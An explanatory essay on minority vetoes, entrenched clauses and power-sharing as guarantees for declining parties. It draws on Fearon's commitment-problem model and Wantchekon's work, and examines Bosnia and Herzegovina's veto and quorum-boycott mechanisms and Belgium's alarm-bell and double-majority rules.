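# Minority vetoes and entrenched rules as guarantees for parties that expect to lose power

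## Why a party that expects to lose power asks for a veto

A minority veto lets a group too small to win a vote block a decision. An entrenched rule is one that a majority cannot change by its ordinary procedure. Drafters of constitutions, peace negotiators, founders of international organisations and company lawyers use both for much the same purpose. One party to a bargain is weak, or expects to become weak, and wants protection that will outlast its strength. A guarantee is any rule or arrangement with that purpose.

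The weaker party, the one that needs a guarantee, is often not yet weak when it asks for one. It may be a minority government that still commands the army but faces a first free election, or a region whose share of the population is shrinking. Such a party can protect itself for now, but it fears that its partner will become a dominant party, strong enough to act without anyone's consent, and will then rewrite their agreement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

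### Fighting early because later promises will not bind

War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of the stakes should nearly always leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two reasons why rational leaders may still fail to agree on one. They may hide or misstate what they know about their own strength and resolve. Or they may have full information but be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, and only this second problem matters for vetoes.

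Fearon's model has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B. In each of an endless series of periods A proposes how to divide a prize worth 1, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and rises to p₂ from the second period onwards. Once it has risen, A will claim as much as it can without provoking a war, and B, whose prospects in a war are now poor, will accept. A would gladly promise restraint in advance, since a promise that B believed would avoid a war. But no third party exists to hold A to its word, so the most that A can deliver is the whole of the first period's prize. B attacks at once if

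δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that each side gives to the next period compared with the present one. Put roughly, war becomes rational for B when its expected decline is large compared with what fighting would cost it. (The formula assumes that A's later demand falls short of the whole prize. If A can take everything, B's position is simply worse.)

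In this model, both sides agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and neither is unusually eager for conquest. B attacks because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects to be attacked later. His historical example is 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise moderation there, but Fearon thought such a deal so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He treated this as only a partial explanation of the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline probably made Berlin more willing to risk a war but did not cause one by itself.

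Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems, not a separate explanation for fighting. His argument responds to the objection that groups fight over a capital city or a throne because it cannot be divided, which leaves no bargain to make. Fearon had made a similar point about strategic territory, that land often looks indivisible when transferring it would strengthen the receiver so much that nobody could trust it not to demand more.

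The argument also applies to groups within one state. In *Containing Fear*, Lake and Rothchild (1996) drew on Fearon's work to trace intense ethnic conflict to "collective fears of the future". They argued that groups look beyond the present balance of power to plausible futures, so even a state that looks strong today may not reassure a group that doubts it will stay strong. Rivalry over jobs, land or language is not enough to cause violence. Czechs and Slovaks, for example, quarrelled over their federation's resources but separated peacefully. Lake and Rothchild named the inability to make binding promises, poor information and the advantage of striking first as three problems that can turn a quarrel into a war, and they expected the three to occur together in practice.

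Civil wars offer some evidence. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) reports that only 20 percent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, against 55 percent of wars between states. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon 2004) compares 128 civil wars from 1945 to 1999 and finds that conflicts over land between a minority on a country's periphery and state-supported migrants of the dominant group lasted especially long. Fearon argues that offers of regional autonomy do not persuade the rebels in these conflicts, because they expect the government to break its promise once it regains strength, under obvious pressure to let more migrants settle there. The pattern fits the theory but does not independently test it, because Fearon built his model to explain regularities he had already found in the data. He wrote that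 he should have set aside a third or a half of the cases to check the result.

### The bargain in numbers

A small example shows where a guarantee matters. Two parties share a budget of 100 in each of five rounds, 500 in all. If they fight in round one, each pays 50 for the war and has an even chance of taking the whole 500, so fighting is worth an average of 250 − 50 = 200 to each party.

From round two, the weaker party's chance of winning drops to 10 percent. A war then would be over the remaining 400, and its value to the weaker party would be 40 − 50 = −10. Since fighting would leave the weaker party worse off than getting nothing, its threat of war is not credible, and it will receive nothing from round two on. The stronger party can try to make up for this in advance by handing over all of round one, but that is worth only 100, while fighting in round one is worth 200, so the weaker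 party fights.

The war destroys 100 of the 500, so both parties would have done better with any peaceful split that gave each more than 200. Such a split is impossible because the weaker party's strength falls too far. If its odds had dropped only to 37.5 percent, a later war would have been worth 150 − 50 = 100 to it. It could then have held out for 100 over the last four rounds and, with the 100 from round one, would have had no reason to fight.

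With a guarantee of 25 in each of the four later rounds, the weaker party gets 100 + 4 × 25 = 200 from settling, the same as from fighting. A slightly larger guarantee would make it prefer to settle. The stronger party gets 4 × 75 = 300 from settling, compared with 200 from war, so it should want the guarantee too.

| What happens | Weaker party | Stronger party |
|---|---|---|
| War in round one | 200 | 200 |
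| Peace, no guarantee | 100 | 400 |
| Peace, with 25 guaranteed in each later round | 200 | 300 |
| The same guarantee, overridden in round two | 100 | 400, less the cost of the override |

The bottom row shows the problem with the guarantee. An override is any way, lawful or not, in which the stronger party sets a guarantee aside. If it does so permanently at the start of round two, it keeps 25 in each of four rounds and gains 100. The weaker party will not go to war over this, because a war is still worth −10 to it. The stronger party will therefore override the guarantee unless doing so brings it losses of more than 100, from whatever source. The weaker party can work this out in round one, when it is still able to fight, and it will then value the guarantee at zero.

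Asking for more protection does not help with this. A guarantee of 50 a round would give the weaker party 300 in total, but it would also double the gain from an override to 200 and leave the stronger party with 200, no better off than after a war. In this example, a workable guarantee lies between 25 and 50 a round, and the lower end is easier to keep. The temptation to override also shrinks as the game nears its known end, so that an override in round five gains only 25. In an open-ended arrangement, the future gain from an override does not shrink over time.

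### Putting a price on breaking the promise

One remedy does not depend on promises. Fearon pointed out that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit some of its new strength, because doing so removes the other side's motive to attack. In the example, the stronger party could limit its growth enough that the weaker party's later odds were 37.5 percent, and no guarantee would be necessary. European powers in the age of the balance of power did something similar when they let rivals make compensating gains. By the same reasoning, the weaker party should be wary of giving up whatever its strength rests on. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the refusal led to a war.

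In *Credible Power-Sharing Agreements* (2000), Leonard Wantchekon worked out another remedy, for parties about to replace a civil war, or the threat of one, with elections. He starts from a minority's fear that the majority will be conciliatory before the vote and repressive once it controls the police and the army. A minority that expects this may start a war or try to secede while it still can.

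In Wantchekon's model, two parties, left and right, can either stay in anarchy or hold an election and divide the benefits of office. If a trusted authority can enforce a contract between them, each party will take part only if the contract gives it at least what it would expect from anarchy, even when it loses. The winner therefore has to leave the loser a share of power. Wantchekon conceded that this share may not reflect what the voters wanted.

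Take the trusted authority away, and the winner can try to seize everything. Wantchekon's solution is for both parties to put some of their people and arms, before the election, into forces that they control jointly and that will punish whichever of them breaks the agreement. A party keeps its word if

(its agreed share) × (value of office) ≥ (chance that a seizure succeeds) × (value of office) − (penalty)

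If office is worth 100, the winner's agreed share is 60 and a seizure has a 90 percent chance of success, the winner gets 60 by keeping the agreement and 90, before any penalty, by breaking it. The penalty must therefore be at least 30. For a loser with a share of 40 and the same chance of success, it must be at least 50. Wantchekon assumes that a force can impose this penalty only if both sides have contributed to it, because an officer corps drawn wholly from one group would leave one party or the other with a reason to break the deal.

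Wantchekon proves that some level of joint contribution is always large enough to deter a breach. But whatever the parties put into the joint force they take out of government, which makes office worth less, and he does not check whether what remains is still better than anarchy. He does correctly identify the difficulty, which is that dividing power on paper does not create the force to back it. The parties have to build that force before the election, while each still has something to withhold.

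### Vetoes, thresholds and entrenched clauses

Guarantees usually take the form of voting rules because parties that share a government or an organisation keep making decisions together, and they cannot write each year's division into the founding text. The table compares the main devices in an imaginary assembly of 100 members, 70 from a larger group and 30 from a smaller one. The last column supposes that the smaller group later falls to 20 seats, as it fears.

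| Device | Meaning | Example with 30 seats | After a fall to 20 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | A right to stop a decision alone | The 30 can stop a law that all the other 70 support | Still works |
| Supermajority | A required share of votes above one half | A law needs 75 votes, so the 70 must win over five others | Fails: the larger group has 80 |
| Double majority | A majority overall and a set level of support inside each group | A law needs 51 votes, among them 16 of the 30 | Still works, with 11 of the 20 |
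| Entrenchment | Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or forbidding its change | Repealing the 75-vote rule itself takes 75 votes | Fails: 80 members can repeal it |
| Power-sharing | Government in which rival groups hold guaranteed places or powers | The smaller group holds three of ten ministries | Works if the number is fixed, weakens if it follows seats |

A supermajority rule protects anyone who can gather a blocking minority, the smallest set of votes that can stop a decision, which here is 26. The rule names no group, so nobody has to decide who belongs to one. But its protection weakens as the weaker party's numbers fall, and that party expects them to fall. A veto or a double majority that names the group still protects it after its numbers fall, but somebody has to decide who counts as a member.

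A voting rule gives hardly any protection unless it is entrenched. If 51 votes can repeal the 75-vote rule, the larger group can repeal it and pass its law the same day. The entrenching clause also has to cover itself, or the majority can repeal that clause first and then the voting rule.

Power-sharing is the broadest term in the table, and authors define it differently. Wantchekon reserves it for temporary arrangements between former enemies who agree to compete in elections. The political scientist Arend Lijphart described a more lasting arrangement, consociation, in which rival groups govern together and each has a veto, a proportional share of public posts and control over its own affairs. Wantchekon objected that full consociation can make election results so predictable and meaningless that voters lose control of the government.

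### A place in the decision or a fixed result

The guarantee in the five-round example fixed the result at 25 a round, however anyone voted. A veto only lets the weaker party block a decision, so its value depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. If last year's budget continues when a new one is blocked, the veto protects what the weaker party already has. If nobody is paid, the weaker party can use the veto to bargain and might get 25 or a good deal more. If the stronger party may spend the money as it likes until there is an agreement, the veto gains the weaker party nothing.

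A fixed result, such as a share of revenue or the right to schooling in one's own language, does not depend on the weaker party's skill or unity in each vote. It suits interests that the party can name in advance, but the drafters must foresee what will matter in twenty years, and someone must interpret their words once the stronger party has an interest in reading them narrowly. With a place in decisions, the party can respond to questions that nobody foresaw. However, it cannot use a veto to get a new road or a police reform, and if it has three of ten cabinet seats and no veto, it can lose every vote. Many settlements therefore combine the two approaches, with a short list of fixed rights and a veto over changes to the list.

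Neither kind solves the problem in the example. A veto does not by itself ensure that the stronger party would lose more than 100 by overriding it. But it does force a breach into the open, because the stronger party has to defy a rule where it might otherwise have won a vote. That may increase the party's losses, by an amount that depends on who notices and what they can do.

Anyone who drafts a guarantee, or has to decide whether to rely on one, needs answers to these questions:

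- Who holds it? The text may name a group, a region, an office or a class of shares, or may leave protection to whoever can collect enough votes. It also matters who speaks for the holder when its members disagree.
- What does it cover? A veto over everything invites paralysis and gives the stronger party more reason to override. A veto over a short list invites disputes about what falls on the list.
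- How do the votes count? The threshold, the base on which to calculate it and the treatment of absent members can each decide whether the weaker party is able to block anything after its decline.
- What happens at a deadlock? The weaker party may hold only a suspensive veto, a right to delay a decision or send it back without stopping it for good. A court or a mediator may step in. If the old rule stays in force meanwhile, deadlock favours whoever likes the old rule.
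- When does it end? A sunset clause, a provision that ends on a set date or event, may make the guarantee easier for the stronger party to accept. It also tells the weaker party when its protection will run out.
- Why would the stronger party comply? The cost of an override may come from jointly controlled forces, as in Wantchekon's model, or from a guarantor, an outside state or body that has promised to enforce the bargain. Whatever the source, it has to be there in round two, after the weaker party's own strength has gone.

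## Deciding who holds the veto and what it covers: Bosnia and Herzegovina

Drafters can protect a minority by giving a veto to a named group, to any minority above a certain size, or to a territory. Of the first two, only the named group can count on keeping the veto as its numbers fall. If a territory holds the veto, nobody has to decide who belongs to the group, since everyone who represents the territory counts, but the veto only helps a group that is in the majority there.

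The drafter also has to decide what the veto covers. A closed list might name language, schools and a few other subjects. An open phrase such as "vital interest" covers threats that nobody foresaw, but the holder can stretch it to almost any bill, so it matters a great deal who decides whether the veto applies. The veto is absolute if the holder decides. A court can decide instead, but the holder then has to trust the court, which may be hard for a party that already expects to lose out in shared institutions.

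Bosnia and Herzegovina uses several of these combinations at once. The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended a war between Bosniaks (mostly Muslim), Serbs (mostly Orthodox) and Croats (mostly Catholic). It kept a single state but divided it into two "entities" with wide powers, Republika Srpska and the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina. *Honouring of obligations and commitments by Bosnia and Herzegovina*, a 2024 report by Németh and Nikoloski for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, gives figures from the only census since the war, held in 2013. Bosniaks were 50.1 percent of the country's population, Serbs 30.8 percent and Croats 15.4 percent. Serbs made up 81 percent of the population in Republika Srpska, while the Federation was 70 percent Bosniak and 22 percent Croat.

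The *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina* (English text from the Office of the High Representative) is an annex to the peace agreement. Article IV requires every law to pass two chambers. The House of Representatives has 42 members, 28 from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has 15 delegates, with five Bosniaks and five Croats from the Federation and five Serbs from Republika Srpska. Seat numbers do not follow the census, so a people keeps its seats even if its population shrinks.

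### The vital-interest veto

Each of the three peoples holds a veto in the House of Peoples. It works as follows:

1. A majority of one people's delegates, three of the five, declares a proposed decision "destructive of a vital interest" of that people. The constitution does not define the phrase.
2. The decision now needs a majority among the Bosniak, the Croat and the Serb delegates present and voting, each counted separately.
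3. If a majority of another people's delegates objects to the declaration, a joint commission of three delegates, one from each people, has five days to settle the dispute.
4. If the commission fails, the Constitutional Court reviews the matter "for procedural regularity" in an expedited process.

If no other constituent people objects, the delegates who made the declaration can defeat the bill by voting against it. If another does object, the outcome may depend on the Constitutional Court, which has interpreted its review for "procedural regularity" more broadly than the phrase suggests. The court's *Decision on Admissibility and Merits* (2017) illustrates the whole procedure.

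In May 2017 Croat delegates proposed an urgent bill on elections to the Presidency, the three-member body that acts as head of state. A Bosniak or Croat candidate in the Federation would have needed a majority in an area consisting mainly of municipalities where the candidate's own people made up at least two thirds of the population. All five Bosniak delegates declared the bill destructive. They argued that it would deepen ethnic discrimination that the European Court of Human Rights had already condemned, and that another clause would shut Bosniaks from three cantons out of the Federation's upper house. The Croat delegates and three of the five Serbs rejected the claim. The joint commission met the same day and split two to one.

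On 6 July the Constitutional Court ruled that the Bosniak delegates had followed the correct procedure but that the bill did not violate a vital interest of their people, so the bill went back to the ordinary voting rules. Had the court agreed with the Bosniak delegates, the bill would have needed a majority among the same five delegates who had just rejected it. For a holder who loses in court, this is a suspensive veto. In 2017 it delayed the bill by about two months.

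### Entity voting

The ordinary voting rules contain a second veto, which belongs to the entities and applies in both chambers. A bill needs a majority of those present and voting, and members are supposed to ensure that it includes at least a third of the votes from each entity. If all 14 Republika Srpska members of the lower house vote, that threshold is five. If the bill falls short in either entity, the chair and deputy chairs have three days to find an agreement. If they fail, a simple majority can still pass the bill unless two thirds or more of the members elected from either entity vote against it.

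Two thirds of 14 is 9.33, so ten members from Republika Srpska can stop any bill in the lower house. That is 24 percent of the chamber. If all 28 Federation members and the other four from Republika Srpska vote in favour, the bill has 32 of 42 votes and still fails. If one of the ten abstains, only nine vote against and the bill passes. (In a note on the chambers' rules, the political scientist Birgit Bahtić-Kunrath describes the two thirds as a share of those present and voting. On that reading, eight would be enough if only 12 of the 14 took part.)

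The rule treats the entities alike but is far more useful to the smaller one. In the lower house, the Federation needs 19 of its 28 members to block a bill. If the whole house votes, a bill fails anyway when 21 members oppose it, so the Federation's veto changes the result only when 19 or 20 of its members are opposed.

Croats gain little from the territorial veto. They make up 22 percent of the Federation's population, so they would hold about six of its 28 seats in the House of Representatives if members matched the census, and blocking takes 19. In the House of Peoples, blocking takes seven of the Federation's ten delegates, and only five are Croats. Serbs are concentrated in one entity, so they can use the territorial veto as an ethnic veto.

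The Presidency has its own veto procedure. Two of its three members can take a decision, and the third then has three days to declare it destructive of a vital interest of his or her entity. Representatives from the member's own side rule on the declaration. The Republika Srpska assembly does so for the Serb member, and the Bosniak or Croat delegates in the Federation's upper house do so for theirs. If two thirds confirm the declaration within ten days, the decision does not take effect. In *Multiple veto-players in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, Golubev (2023) counts eight actors who can stop a change: the three members of the Presidency, the three groups in the House of Peoples and the two entity delegations in the lower house.

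### Which veto the politicians used

*Of veto players and entity-voting* (Bahtić-Kunrath, 2011) compares the bills that passed with those that failed in the 2006 to 2010 parliamentary term, using the minutes of all but two sessions of each chamber. Most of the failed bills were rejected at first reading through entity voting, and delegates from both entities were responsible. Laws that Bosnia needed for its European Partnership, a set of reform priorities agreed with the EU, had particular difficulty passing.

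Delegates had invoked the vital-interest veto only four times in 11 years, according to an earlier study by Kasim Trnka that Bahtić-Kunrath cites. In the term she studied, the only case came in May 2008, when the Bosniak delegates invoked it against a non-binding resolution in favour of a Croat public broadcaster. The Constitutional Court found no violation of their vital interest, and she suspects the ruling discouraged others from trying.

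Her explanation for the difference is that a vital-interest claim may not stop a bill for good, because a court can reject the claim. Those who use entity voting do not have to give a reason, and no court reviews their decision. The make-up of the Constitutional Court may also make entity voting more attractive to Serb politicians, because the Republika Srpska assembly selects only two of the nine judges, while the Federation's lower house selects four and the president of the European Court of Human Rights selects three.

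This probably explains the Serb delegates' choice better than the Croats'. Croat delegates could not use entity voting on their own, yet they never invoked the vital-interest veto between 2006 and 2010. They may have had less need to, because the Council of Ministers, the state government, normally needed the vote of at least one minister from each people to send a bill to parliament. The Croat ministers could therefore stop a government bill before it got there.

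The study also does not establish how much damage entity voting did. Bahtić-Kunrath had no objective way to rank purely domestic laws, so she counted a law as significant if it mattered for the European Partnership. Her results therefore cannot show whether the domestic bills that failed were mostly important or mostly minor. She concluded, however, that entity voting discourages compromise, since delegates who can block a bill without penalty have little reason to negotiate over it. According to the Forum of Federations' *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2006), opponents of a package of constitutional changes in 2006 reportedly voted against it mainly because it kept entity voting.

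### Blocking by staying away

The House of Peoples can meet only if nine delegates are present, including at least three from each people. The rule stops two peoples from legislating when the third is absent. It also lets any three of a people's five delegates block the entire agenda by staying away.

| Method | Smallest group that can use it | What it stops | Domestic referee |
|---|---|---|---|
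| Vital-interest veto | 3 of one people's 5 delegates | One decision | Constitutional Court, if another people objects |
| Entity voting, lower house | 10 of 14 from Republika Srpska, or 19 of 28 from the Federation | One decision | None |
| Entity voting, House of Peoples | 4 of 5 from Republika Srpska, or 7 of 10 from the Federation | One decision | None |
| Breaking the quorum | 3 of one people's 5 delegates | The whole session | None |

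The boycott became routine in the term that began after the 2022 elections. Three of the five Serb delegates belong to the SNSD, the party of the long-time Republika Srpska leader Milorad Dodik, so that party alone can block a session by staying away. Ten delegates came to an urgent session on 27 April 2026, but it could not go ahead because only two of them were Serbs (Zorlak 2026, *Dom naroda PSBiH ponovno bez kvoruma, delegati iz SNSD-a se nisu pojavili*). According to *Dom naroda pod stalnom blokadom SNSD-a*, a report in the Sarajevo newspaper Avaz, more than 15 sessions had been broken off during the term. The Croat party HDZ has sometimes joined the boycott, as it did in March 2026.

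The Office of the High Representative's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) found that every law the lower house had recently passed was waiting for the House of Peoples. Some were laws Bosnia had to pass before beginning EU accession talks. Others concerned state employees' pay or temporary cuts in fuel duty, which are hard to describe as threats to the survival of a people. The constitution's drafters limited one veto to vital interests and made its use subject to review, but the quorum rule lets the same number of delegates stop any bill without claiming that a vital interest is at stake.

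### People without a veto

Bosnia's constitution calls citizens who are not Bosniaks, Croats or Serbs "Others". They can sit in the House of Representatives but cannot stand for the Presidency or the House of Peoples. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, a case brought by a Roma and a Jewish citizen, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in December 2009 that this exclusion was discriminatory.

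The exclusion also applies to Serbs who live in the Federation and to Bosniaks and Croats who live in Republika Srpska, because the Serb member of the Presidency must come from Republika Srpska and the Bosniak and Croat members from the Federation. In the later case of *Pilav*, the European court found discrimination against a Bosniak in Republika Srpska who could not stand for the Presidency. Bosniaks made up 14 percent of that entity's population in the 2013 census.

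Bosnia has not changed the rules. Németh and Nikoloski noted that the 2022 elections were the fourth under a framework that the 2009 judgment had found unlawful, and that the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers had passed five interim resolutions demanding reform. Any amendment must pass the same parliament, where the parties that benefit from the present rules can block it. This makes the vetoes hard to change for the people they leave out, as well as for a future majority.

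### The case for keeping them

Serb and Croat defenders of the vetoes point out that Bosniaks are just over half the population, so under plain majority rule they could, if they voted together, pass laws without a single Serb or Croat vote. The defenders argue that neither of the smaller peoples would have reason to trust a promise that the majority will be considerate.

Croats also complain about who speaks for them. Any voter in the Federation may vote for either its Bosniak or its Croat member of the Presidency. Since Bosniaks outnumber Croats there by about three to one, Bosniak voters can decide who fills the Croat seat and so who holds the Croat veto in the Presidency. The 2017 election bill was an attempt to prevent this. In July 2026, a headline shown alongside Dnevnik.ba's *PIC imenovao Louisa Crishocka za privremenog visokog predstavnika* (2026) quoted the Croat politician Filipović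 as saying that if Croats could not protect their rights, it was legitimate to consider other forms of political organisation.

The SNSD delegate Nikola Špirić blames the boycotts on those who call the sessions. When he walked out in February 2026, ATV's *Дом народа на почетку сједнице остао без кворума* (2026) quoted him as saying that calling sessions in this way continued the blockade of the chamber. He said he supported the constituent status of the peoples but not their submission, and he called on the heads of the three groups to seek consensus. His complaint in July was more specific. According to Federalna's *Sjednica Doma naroda PSBiH prekinuta zbog nedostatka kvoruma* (2026), the chamber's leadership had agreed on an agenda with two bills, and other delegates then proposed 11 more items, eight or nine of them laws that his group said it had not had time to study. A minority that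 cannot control the agenda has reason to fear surprise votes, but that justifies a delay, not a boycott, and the Serb delegates already had a veto for any bill they could not accept.

Serb leaders also appeal to the original bargain, under which the entities keep every power that the constitution does not expressly give to the state. Under the slogan of the "original Dayton", they want to reverse the later growth of state institutions. The High Representative's 2026 report describes the slogan as a new name for secessionist policy, and notes that Republika Srpska's leadership signed a lobbying contract that named independence as the ultimate goal. Deadlock harms a party that needs the state to work, which gives it a reason to bargain. But if Serb leaders are seeking independence, they gain from deadlock because it helps them show that the state is unworkable, and no choice of veto threshold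 will change that.

### The High Representative's override

Like some other settlements, Bosnia's relies on an outside guarantor as well as voting rules. The Dayton agreement created a High Representative to oversee its civilian side. The Peace Implementation Council, a body of about 50 countries and organisations, appoints the High Representative through its steering board. The Bonn powers allow the High Representative to dismiss elected officials and enact laws, including those blocked by any of the domestic vetoes.

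In 2024 the High Representative Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, used these powers to change the election law. Németh and Nikoloski regretted that he had to, because the parties largely agreed on the substance. Their observation supports a criticism in the European Stability Initiative's *Don't believe the Hype* that Bosnian parties routinely warn of collapse and international organisations then step in to mediate. If an outsider will pass the necessary laws, a party can keep blocking them without facing the consequences of deadlock or the blame for a compromise.

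The powers also depend on foreign backing. When an earlier High Representative, Valentin Inzko, imposed eight laws in 2009, Dodik rejected them and threatened to pull Serb representatives out of the state government. Inzko had too little international support to punish him, according to Bahtić-Kunrath. But in February 2025, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years for defying Schmidt's decisions. He lost the presidency of Republika Srpska that summer, but his party's candidate won the election to replace him, and the party's three delegates in the House of Peoples could still break the quorum.

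Schmidt resigned on 11 May 2026. A news agency report, Watson's *Nur Übergangsnachfolger für Bosnien-Beauftragten Schmidt*, attributed the resignation to American pressure and cited media accounts of a dispute over state land for a gas pipeline that US investors wanted to build. The steering board could not agree on a successor. According to European Western Balkans' *Louis J. Crishock appointed as the Acting High Representative for BiH* (2026), the board made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from 1 July and gave itself until 14 July to choose a permanent successor. The United States backed an Italian diplomat, and the European governments backed a French one.

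The dispute over names reflected a disagreement about the office itself. The Trump administration wanted to reduce its role sharply, while the Europeans thought it was too early to do so. Without the Bonn powers, a High Representative could not legislate around a boycott, so three absent delegates could hold up a law indefinitely. Politicians in Republika Srpska have long called for the office to close. Primorski dnevnik's *Schmidt odhaja s položaja visokega predstavnika v BiH* reported that politicians in the Federation warn that closing it could further destabilise the country.

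## Choosing between delay and a double majority: Belgium

Most of Bosnia's vetoes can stop a bill for good. Belgium's French-speaking minority has that power over a limited set of laws, mainly those that define the structure of the state. It can delay most other bills by about a month, after which the majority may pass the same text.

French speakers bargained for these protections while their power was shrinking. In Belgium's first census, in 1846, 57 percent of the population mostly spoke Flemish or Dutch and 42 percent French or Walloon, yet French remained the language of government well into the twentieth century. Reuchamps (2005), in *La parité linguistique au sein du conseil des ministres*, counts 157 French-speaking and 89 Dutch-speaking ministers in the governments of 1918 to 1940. After the Second World War, Flemings (the Dutch speakers of the north) who had gone to school in their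 own language reached senior posts and demanded equality. In 1963 a political working group recorded that the Walloons, the French speakers of the south, expected to become a smaller minority and feared that a Flemish majority would decide matters affecting their fundamental interests.

The two sides made a trade in the constitutional revision of 1970. The Flemings obtained cultural autonomy. Each language community had a council that could legislate on culture and much of education, and the national parliament could not amend or repeal the council's decrees. The French speakers obtained three protections in national politics: the alarm bell, special-majority laws and a cabinet with equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers.

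### The alarm bell

Article 54 of the constitution sets out the alarm-bell procedure, which covers any bill except budgets and laws that already need a special majority (translated in Constitute Project, *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, 2025).

1. At least three quarters of the members of one language group sign a motion declaring that a bill could "gravely damage relations between the Communities". They must give reasons and table the motion before the final vote.
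2. Parliament suspends work on the bill and refers the motion to the Council of Ministers, the federal cabinet.
3. The cabinet has thirty days to give a reasoned opinion. It then invites the chamber to vote on the opinion or on the bill, with amendments if necessary.
4. The same language group cannot use the procedure again on the same bill.

No court checks whether the danger is real. Drafters can afford to leave out a referee when the motion buys only time.

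After the June 2010 election, the lower house had 88 members in its Dutch group and 62 in its French group (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 2010). A French-speaking motion needed signatures from at least three quarters of the French group, or 47 members, so 16 members could block it by refusing to sign. Group sizes can change, because seats follow population and members from Brussels join a group according to the language in which they take their oath, but the threshold moves only slightly. A group of 60 would need 45 signatures, and a group of 64 would need 48.

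The referral would give the minority little protection if the majority also controlled the cabinet. Fifteen ministers chosen in proportion to the 2010 Chamber would include nine Dutch speakers and six French speakers. Article 99 instead requires equal numbers, with the possible exception of the prime minister, so a full cabinet has seven ministers from each side and a prime minister. Supporters of the rule argued in 1970 that a cabinet meant to arbitrate between the communities should represent them equally.

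The prime minister has usually been a Dutch speaker, so a vote strictly along language lines could still go eight to seven against the French speakers. But the French speakers can also threaten to resign together, which is more powerful than their votes because the remaining ministers cannot lawfully form a cabinet without them.

Article 99 sets the number of ministers from each language group, regardless of how much support their parties have. A government could be supported by 64 Dutch-speaking and 12 French-speaking members, a bare majority of the 150. Half of its ministers would be French-speaking, but the other 50 members of the French group might be in opposition. Those 50 could sound the alarm bell, but their complaint would go to French-speaking ministers who had already chosen to govern without them.

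### Laws that need both language groups

Article 4 lays down a stricter rule for changing the boundaries of Belgium's language regions. Other articles apply the same rule to the powers of the Regions and to the composition of most regional and community parliaments. Such a law has to meet three conditions in each chamber:

- A majority of the members of each language group is present.
- A majority of the votes cast in each group is in favour.
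- The votes in favour from the two groups together make up at least two thirds of all votes cast.

This is a double majority, like Bosnia's entity voting and Northern Ireland's cross-community consent. With all 150 members of the 2010 Chamber voting, a law needed 45 Dutch-speaking votes, 32 French-speaking votes and a two-thirds total of 100. The two group majorities add up to 77, so the law needed another 23 votes from either group. If all 88 Dutch speakers were in favour, 12 French speakers would be enough to reach two thirds, but the law would still need 32 French-speaking votes. So 31 French-speaking members, 21 percent of the Chamber, could defeat a law that the other 119 members supported.

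The Senate's groups have fixed sizes of 35 and 24, and one German-speaking senator belongs to neither. The table uses those numbers and the 2010 figures for the Chamber.

| | Alarm bell | Special-majority law |
|---|---|---|
| French speakers needed in the Chamber | 47 of 62 to sign | 31 of 62 to block |
| Dutch speakers needed in the Chamber | 66 of 88 to sign | 44 of 88 to block |
| French speakers needed in the Senate | 18 of 24 to sign | 12 of 24 to block |
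| Dutch speakers needed in the Senate | 27 of 35 to sign | 18 of 35 to block |
| Result | Up to thirty days' delay, once per bill | The law fails |

Delaying an ordinary bill therefore takes more French-speaking members than defeating a special-majority law. They can also block a special-majority law by staying away, since 31 absences would leave the French group without a majority present. But a boycott cannot stop ordinary business, unlike in Bosnia's House of Peoples, because the Chamber needs only 76 members present, whatever their language, and the Dutch group has enough members to meet that quorum alone.

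### Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde

The constitution requires a special majority to move a language boundary, but an ordinary law is normally enough to redraw an electoral district. This difference led to the longest test of the alarm bell. The Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde district joined bilingual Brussels to a surrounding area in Dutch-speaking Flanders, so French speakers in the suburbs could vote for the capital's French-speaking parties. Many of them lived in six Flemish municipalities where residents had special rights to use French. In a report for the Council of Europe, *Situation de la population francophone vivant dans la périphérie bruxelloise*, Columberg (1998) found that French speakers were a large part of the population there, in places a majority, and that the Flemish government was increasingly restricting those rights as far as the law allowed.

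In July 2004 the parties in the Flemish government agreed to seek a division of the district "without delay". French-speaking parties opposed it and warned that they would sound the alarm bell. This forced the federal government to take up the dispute, but no settlement followed. In November 2007 Flemish members voted for the division in a committee of the Chamber. Their language group had more than enough votes to pass it in the full Chamber.

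The French speakers instead delayed the bill through the parliament of the French Community, which started a conflict-of-interest procedure. This procedure allows one of Belgium's parliaments to suspend a bill in another while they negotiate. It lasted 120 days, four times the thirty days that Article 54 gives the cabinet to deliver an opinion. When it ran out on 8 May 2008, Flemish members moved to revive the bill. The Belgian civic-education centre CPCP (2008) thought that French-speaking politicians had avoided the alarm bell because its consequences might be irreversible. Their caution makes sense, since they could use the alarm bell only once, and a cabinet forced to give an opinion so quickly might break up over it.

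They sounded the alarm bell on 29 April 2010, when Flemish parties pressed ahead with the division in the full Chamber, as Wasaweb's *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010) reported that day. But the government had already fallen and was poorly placed to broker a compromise within thirty days. Voters elected a new Chamber on 13 June, and forming a government then took 541 days.

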